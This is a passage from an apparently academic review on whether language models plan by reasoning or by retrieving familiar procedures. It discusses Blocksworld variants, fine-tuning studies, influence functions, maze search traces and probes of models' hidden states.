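
LexiCon should have compared the constrained 14-step problem with an unconstrained problem that also takes 14 steps, rather than with the four-step original. It already computes the length of the shortest plan for every problem, so much of what this comparison requires is in place.

The four-block example shows why matching problems by plan length isn't enough. The shortest plan has four steps with or without the ban on putting blocks down. The ban only removes options, so a search that tries all short plans first has fewer states to examine. By those measures, the altered problem is no harder. But the ordinary rules allow two four-step plans, with C on the table or on D, and the ban leaves only one. Mistakes also become permanent, because a block that leaves the table can never return to it. Moving B onto D can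 be undone under the ordinary rules, but under the ban it makes the goal unreachable. A fair comparison would also need to consider how many plans work and how many moves lead to dead ends.

Problems that match perfectly on these measures are equally hard for a search program, but they may not be for a language model. The model may, for example, have trouble applying an extra sentence throughout the plan. Adding a constraint that the usual plan already satisfies can test for this. In the four-block problem, the prompt could forbid stacking D on C. If the model's score falls, the extra sentence is causing trouble, since the usual plan still works.

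Failed plans can also help show whether a model retrieved a familiar plan or found the changed task harder. Retrieval should mostly produce plans that were valid before the change, whereas greater difficulty should produce all kinds of errors, including actions that break the ordinary rules. In CoPE, Huang and colleagues found both plans that ignored the constraint and plans that broke ordinary preconditions. Running every failed plan under the original rules would show how many would have worked before the change.

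## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

In the tests described so far, researchers change the prompt and infer from the resulting plan how the model produced it. They can get more direct evidence by choosing the training examples, estimating which documents influenced an answer, or examining what the model computes as it writes.

### Training on known plans

After fine-tuning on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved only 122 of 600 new ones. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested that such models learn the statistical features of their examples rather than cause and effect. But the result isn't good evidence of retrieval either, since a model that had stored a sound procedure for stacking blocks would have solved far more than 20%. GPT-3 may have learned little from its examples.

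Later models learned much more from this kind of training. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. It then solved at least 98.5% of new problems in each domain when the plans were about as long as those in training.

When Blocksworld problems needed 17 to 32 actions instead of 3 to 16, the model's success rate fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. Occasional slips can't explain this drop, because if mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, plans three times as long would still succeed about 96% of the time. Even when given the first 15 actions of a correct plan, which left a remainder of familiar length, the best version of the model completed only 54% of the long problems, though it first had to work out what those 15 actions had done.

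The model wrote no valid plans in two domains it hadn't trained on, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a domain called Storage. Some changes to its training let far more of its plans there run from start to finish, but none of those plans reached its goal. Shuffling the sentences in the training prompts raised the share that could run to the end from about 20% to 75.5%. When the model also had to state each action's preconditions and effects as it planned, the share reached 100%.

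A model that follows a new domain's rules but makes no progress toward the goal is doing part of what reasoning requires. Qwen2's 100% executability in the Tower of Hanoi is less impressive than it sounds, because a plan that only moves one disc back and forth counts as executable. The puzzle is also famous, so Qwen2 may have already known its rules.

Reinforcement learning seemed to help more. Huang and colleagues gave the model full reward for a valid plan and partial reward for a plan that shared a long unbroken sequence of steps with a reference plan. Its success rate in the two unseen domains rose from zero to 12.5%, which they interpret as a sign of general planning strategies. However, the model without this training solved 12.2% when it had three attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning may therefore have mostly helped the model produce plans it could already find, but in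 fewer attempts.

Training only on correct plans may also be part of the problem. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B solved 29.4% of Blocksworld problems after training on correct plans alone, and 50.4% after training that also taught it to back out of dead ends. Backing out helped with about 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only the second version solved, so most of the gain must have come from something else in the training.

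### Old actions in a renamed domain

Huang and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned model on Blocksworld with the misleading names from PlanBench, which it hadn't seen in training. None of its plans was valid or even executable. The prompt listed actions such as "attack" and "succumb", but the model used actions from ordinary Blocksworld, such as "put down", even when the researchers supplied the first step in the new vocabulary. One plan included putting down an "object 1" that didn't exist in either version of the problem.

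Actions borrowed from ordinary Blocksworld are clearer evidence of retrieval than a low score. Losing track of symbols could explain why a model writes "attack" where it needed "feast", but not why it writes an action that the prompt never mentions. The borrowed actions often formed a sequence that could run in ordinary Blocksworld, although the blocks in it didn't correspond to the objects in the problem. The model had evidently retrieved the general form of such plans.

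Huang and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the model had linked the disguised problem to Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro does this with several disguised domains, but it translates its plan back into the names in the prompt. The fine-tuned model may also have been responding to the prompt's layout, which was the same in both versions.

The fine-tuning probably caused much of this behaviour. The models that Valmeekam and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning in 2023 used only the actions in the domain description, even though most of their plans failed. A model trained on thousands of Blocksworld problems with the same four actions can learn to produce plans without using the list of actions in the description.

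### When one domain accounts for the drop

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a very small model, on 40,000 problems from ten domains, each paired with a plan from a classical planner. When the problems kept the original names, the model solved 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

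They then trained another copy on problems with meaningless names such as "a_0" and "p_3", and tested it on renamed problems too. Every problem had its own set of names, so the model couldn't learn that a particular symbol always meant "pick up". Training began with the original names and gradually introduced renamed problems. In a third version, the names stayed the same but the plans lost their step numbers, brackets and end marker. These are the percentages of valid plans in five of the ten domains, with 100 problems in each:

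| Domain | Original | Renamed | Simpler plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 |

Renaming lowered the average by 11.5 points, but Maintenance alone accounts for 9.8 of those. Across the other nine domains, the average fell by only about two points. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that the model relied on symbols keeping the same meaning from one Maintenance problem to the next, but it is unclear why this would matter so much more in Maintenance than in the other domains.

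Changing the format of the plans lowered the average score by almost as much as renaming did, and reduced success in Blocksworld to nearly zero. Since brackets and step numbers contain no knowledge about blocks, a drop this large can occur without names losing their meaning. The Blocksworld score with the original names also varied during training, from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three, so the rise to 100% under renaming may be chance.

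The names changed with every renamed Blocksworld problem, so the model must have used the domain description to find out what each symbol did, or at least used the order in which the description listed the actions. It could then have applied a procedure it had learned for Blocksworld, which would explain why it solved every renamed Blocksworld problem but none from Rover or Briefcase. In those two domains it made few precondition errors, but its plans looped or wandered, much like the executable plans that never reached their goals in the study by Huang and colleagues.

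Kambhampati's claim that fine-tuning turns planning into memory fits these small models fairly well, if memory includes procedures as well as whole plans. The models solved new problems, so they weren't just looking up old solutions, but what they had learned mostly didn't carry over to new domains. We can't assume the same of frontier models, which have far more varied training and write long reasoning before they answer. Neither study trained its model to write long reasoning on the scale of a reasoning model.

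### Tracing an answer to documents

Nobody chooses the ordinary training text of a large model problem by problem, so researchers need another way to find out what an answer came from. The most direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, but an influence function can estimate the result:

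influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and f is the log probability that the model gives to an answer. L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on document x. The two gradients, marked ∇, describe how f and L change when the parameters change slightly, and H describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if learning from it makes the answer more likely.

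Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pieces of training text by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved short arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation.

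For 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions, the 7B model's 500 most influential documents included one that contained the answer. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents outside the top 500 contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers to reasoning questions weren't simply missing from the sample.

The influential documents for reasoning questions contained methods. For every slope question, the 35B model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. Ruis and colleagues call such reasoning unlike retrieval mainly because of this pattern.

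Ruis and colleagues tested the method by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. But the main rankings cover only a small sample of the original training text and leave out the later fine-tuning. If the decisive documents for a question are rare, the sample could easily miss them. The researchers think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, since the documents they found were relevant and the pattern was consistent across questions.

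These results make a strict divide between reasoning and retrieval hard to defend, because the models needed stored text for both kinds of question. It gave them the facts for factual questions and the methods for reasoning questions. To plan breakfast, a model probably needs both facts, such as that milk is usually in the fridge, and methods, such as opening the door before reaching inside.

Learning how to manipulate information may still be partly separable from learning facts. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training models first on abstract data with no everyday meaning helped them learn from ordinary text, code and mathematics afterwards.

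A procedure for stacking blocks, unlike the formula for a slope, can fail when a prompt changes the rules. Influence estimates could help show whether a model follows the procedure anyway. Researchers could compute them for the four-block problem under ordinary rules and again with the ban on putting blocks down. If the same documents about flattening stacks still made the model more likely to produce a plan that fails under the ban, this would be good evidence that it was retrieving the procedure without checking the rules.

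### Search traces from the wrong maze

A reasoning model's written steps look like a record of how it found its plan. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, give the details of the maze experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues cite against this view. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to find paths on a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned from solutions alone. Others also learned from traces of A*, which repeatedly explores the cell n with the lowest value of

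g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. The trace lists every cell that A* considers and explores, so a program can check whether a model's trace follows the algorithm correctly.

For a third group of models, the researchers shuffled the search traces so that each maze was followed by a different maze's trace and then by its own correct solution. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, using traces written in English. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on three kinds of maze. All the models in it were trained only on the first kind.

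| Training examples | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small models trained from scratch* | | | |
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| With correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| With traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| *Qwen3-8B* | | | |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| With correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
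| With traces from other mazes | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small models needed the extra text, or trace, but it hardly mattered whether the trace was about the right maze. Models trained with the wrong traces often did slightly better. Reinforcement learning widened the gap on familiar mazes, where accuracy reached 99.5% with the wrong traces and 89.6% with the correct ones. In another pair of small models, trained on cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the one with correct traces from 56% to 89% on such mazes, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

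Qwen3-8B, by contrast, did better when trained on correct traces than on swapped ones for every kind of maze. On mazes with long corridors, the scores were 99.3% and 76.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because Qwen3-8B improved greatly over its untrained score even with swapped traces. But it improved about as much when trained on solutions alone, so it is fairer to conclude that the content of the traces did matter for this model.

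A model can write an irrelevant trace and still give a correct answer, so a sensible-looking trace doesn't prove that the model found its plan through the reasoning in the trace. But the experiments don't show that frontier models' traces are usually irrelevant. Nobody trains those models on deliberately mismatched reasoning, and the pretrained model in the experiment did better when its traces made sense.

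The experiments also measured how unreliable trace length is. The rank correlation between the length of a small model's trace and the length of the real A* search was 0.98 on mazes like those in training, but only 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind of maze. So when a reasoning model writes more about a renamed planning problem, the extra text could reflect unfamiliarity as well as additional reasoning.

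Traces can still provide clues. In a summary of Gemini's reasoning, Bohnet and colleagues noticed that the model treated an unordered list of facts as a set of towers, which they attributed to prior knowledge of Blocksworld. That was one reason they rewrote the problem as a graph. Such a clue is worth following up with a new test, as they did, but the trace alone doesn't show what produced the plan.

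### What a model represents as it plans

At every layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can check whether a hidden state contains a particular fact by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict it. If a probe can predict from the hidden state whether block B has nothing on top of it, that information is available to the model, although the model may not use it.

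*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) used probes on models fine-tuned on valid action sequences. The hidden states encoded whether an action was allowed, along with some facts about the current state. In some cases they distinguished allowed from forbidden actions even when the model's output probabilities did not. A model can therefore write a forbidden step even though it has the information needed to reject it. Adding random walks to the training data, which are sequences of valid actions not aimed at a goal, helped the models represent the domain more completely.

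Huang and colleagues trained their model to write a special marker after a wrong step. The version that spotted errors best caught 99% of planted mistakes, and about 90% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but the training hardly helped it plan. On one Blocksworld problem, a model trained this way kept flagging its own moves as wrong and then trying to move the same block again, when it should have moved the block underneath.

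Researchers can also look for a map of the domain in a model's weights. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) compares the weights of small models trained on known paths with the true map of allowed moves. In one test, the map covers the 73 states of four-block Blocksworld, and the model has to list the states between a start and a goal. A model that learns such a map can combine familiar moves into new routes, but it has learned which moves the rules allow rather than the rules themselves, so its map would be wrong if the rules changed.

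Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ-32B's hidden states for words such as "attack" while it reasoned about Mystery Blocksworld, where the model has to learn what each action means from the prompt. They then compared the hidden states for the same action under different names. Early on, the hidden states mostly reflected the particular words. As QwQ reasoned, the hidden states for the same action became more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and began joining them into plans.

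To test whether these changes affected the answers, they collected the later hidden states from successful attempts and mixed them into an early part of new attempts. If h is the original hidden state and v is the one they added, the replacement was

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

rescaled to the same overall size as h. This raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points under some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. In the deeper layers, a v averaged over many disguises worked better than one from the same disguise, and both worked better than random numbers. QwQ had evidently formed a representation of each action that was partly independent of its name, and that representation helped it solve problems.

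In the early layers, even random numbers improved accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the noise disrupted the everyday meanings of the words, which supports the view that misleading names interfere with planning. Two other results are reasons for caution. QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when the researchers replaced the hidden states of all the actions with a single one, so it must have had other ways to tell them apart. Subtracting the learned representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

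This is some of the best evidence that a model uses the stated rules to work out what unfamiliar actions do, but it is weaker evidence about how the model then plans. The hidden states for the disguised actions also came to resemble those QwQ formed while solving ordinary Blocksworld, so QwQ might have translated "attack" into something like "pick up" and then followed a remembered procedure for stacking blocks, without mentioning Blocksworld.

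In a more decisive experiment, researchers would look in the model's hidden states for the next few states or goals of the plan before the model writes them. In the four-block problem that forbids putting blocks on the table, for example, they could check whether the hidden states already represent C as ending up on D while the model is still lifting C off A. If the hidden states represented C on the table, the model would be following the usual plan, regardless of what it wrote about the new rule.

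Ordinary Blocksworld is a common-sense domain, so this work is relevant to common-sense planning. But these studies looked inside models working on formal puzzles with a handful of actions. They didn't examine a model planning a breakfast, which draws on knowledge of where people keep milk, what a clean pan is for and many other things that no prompt lists.
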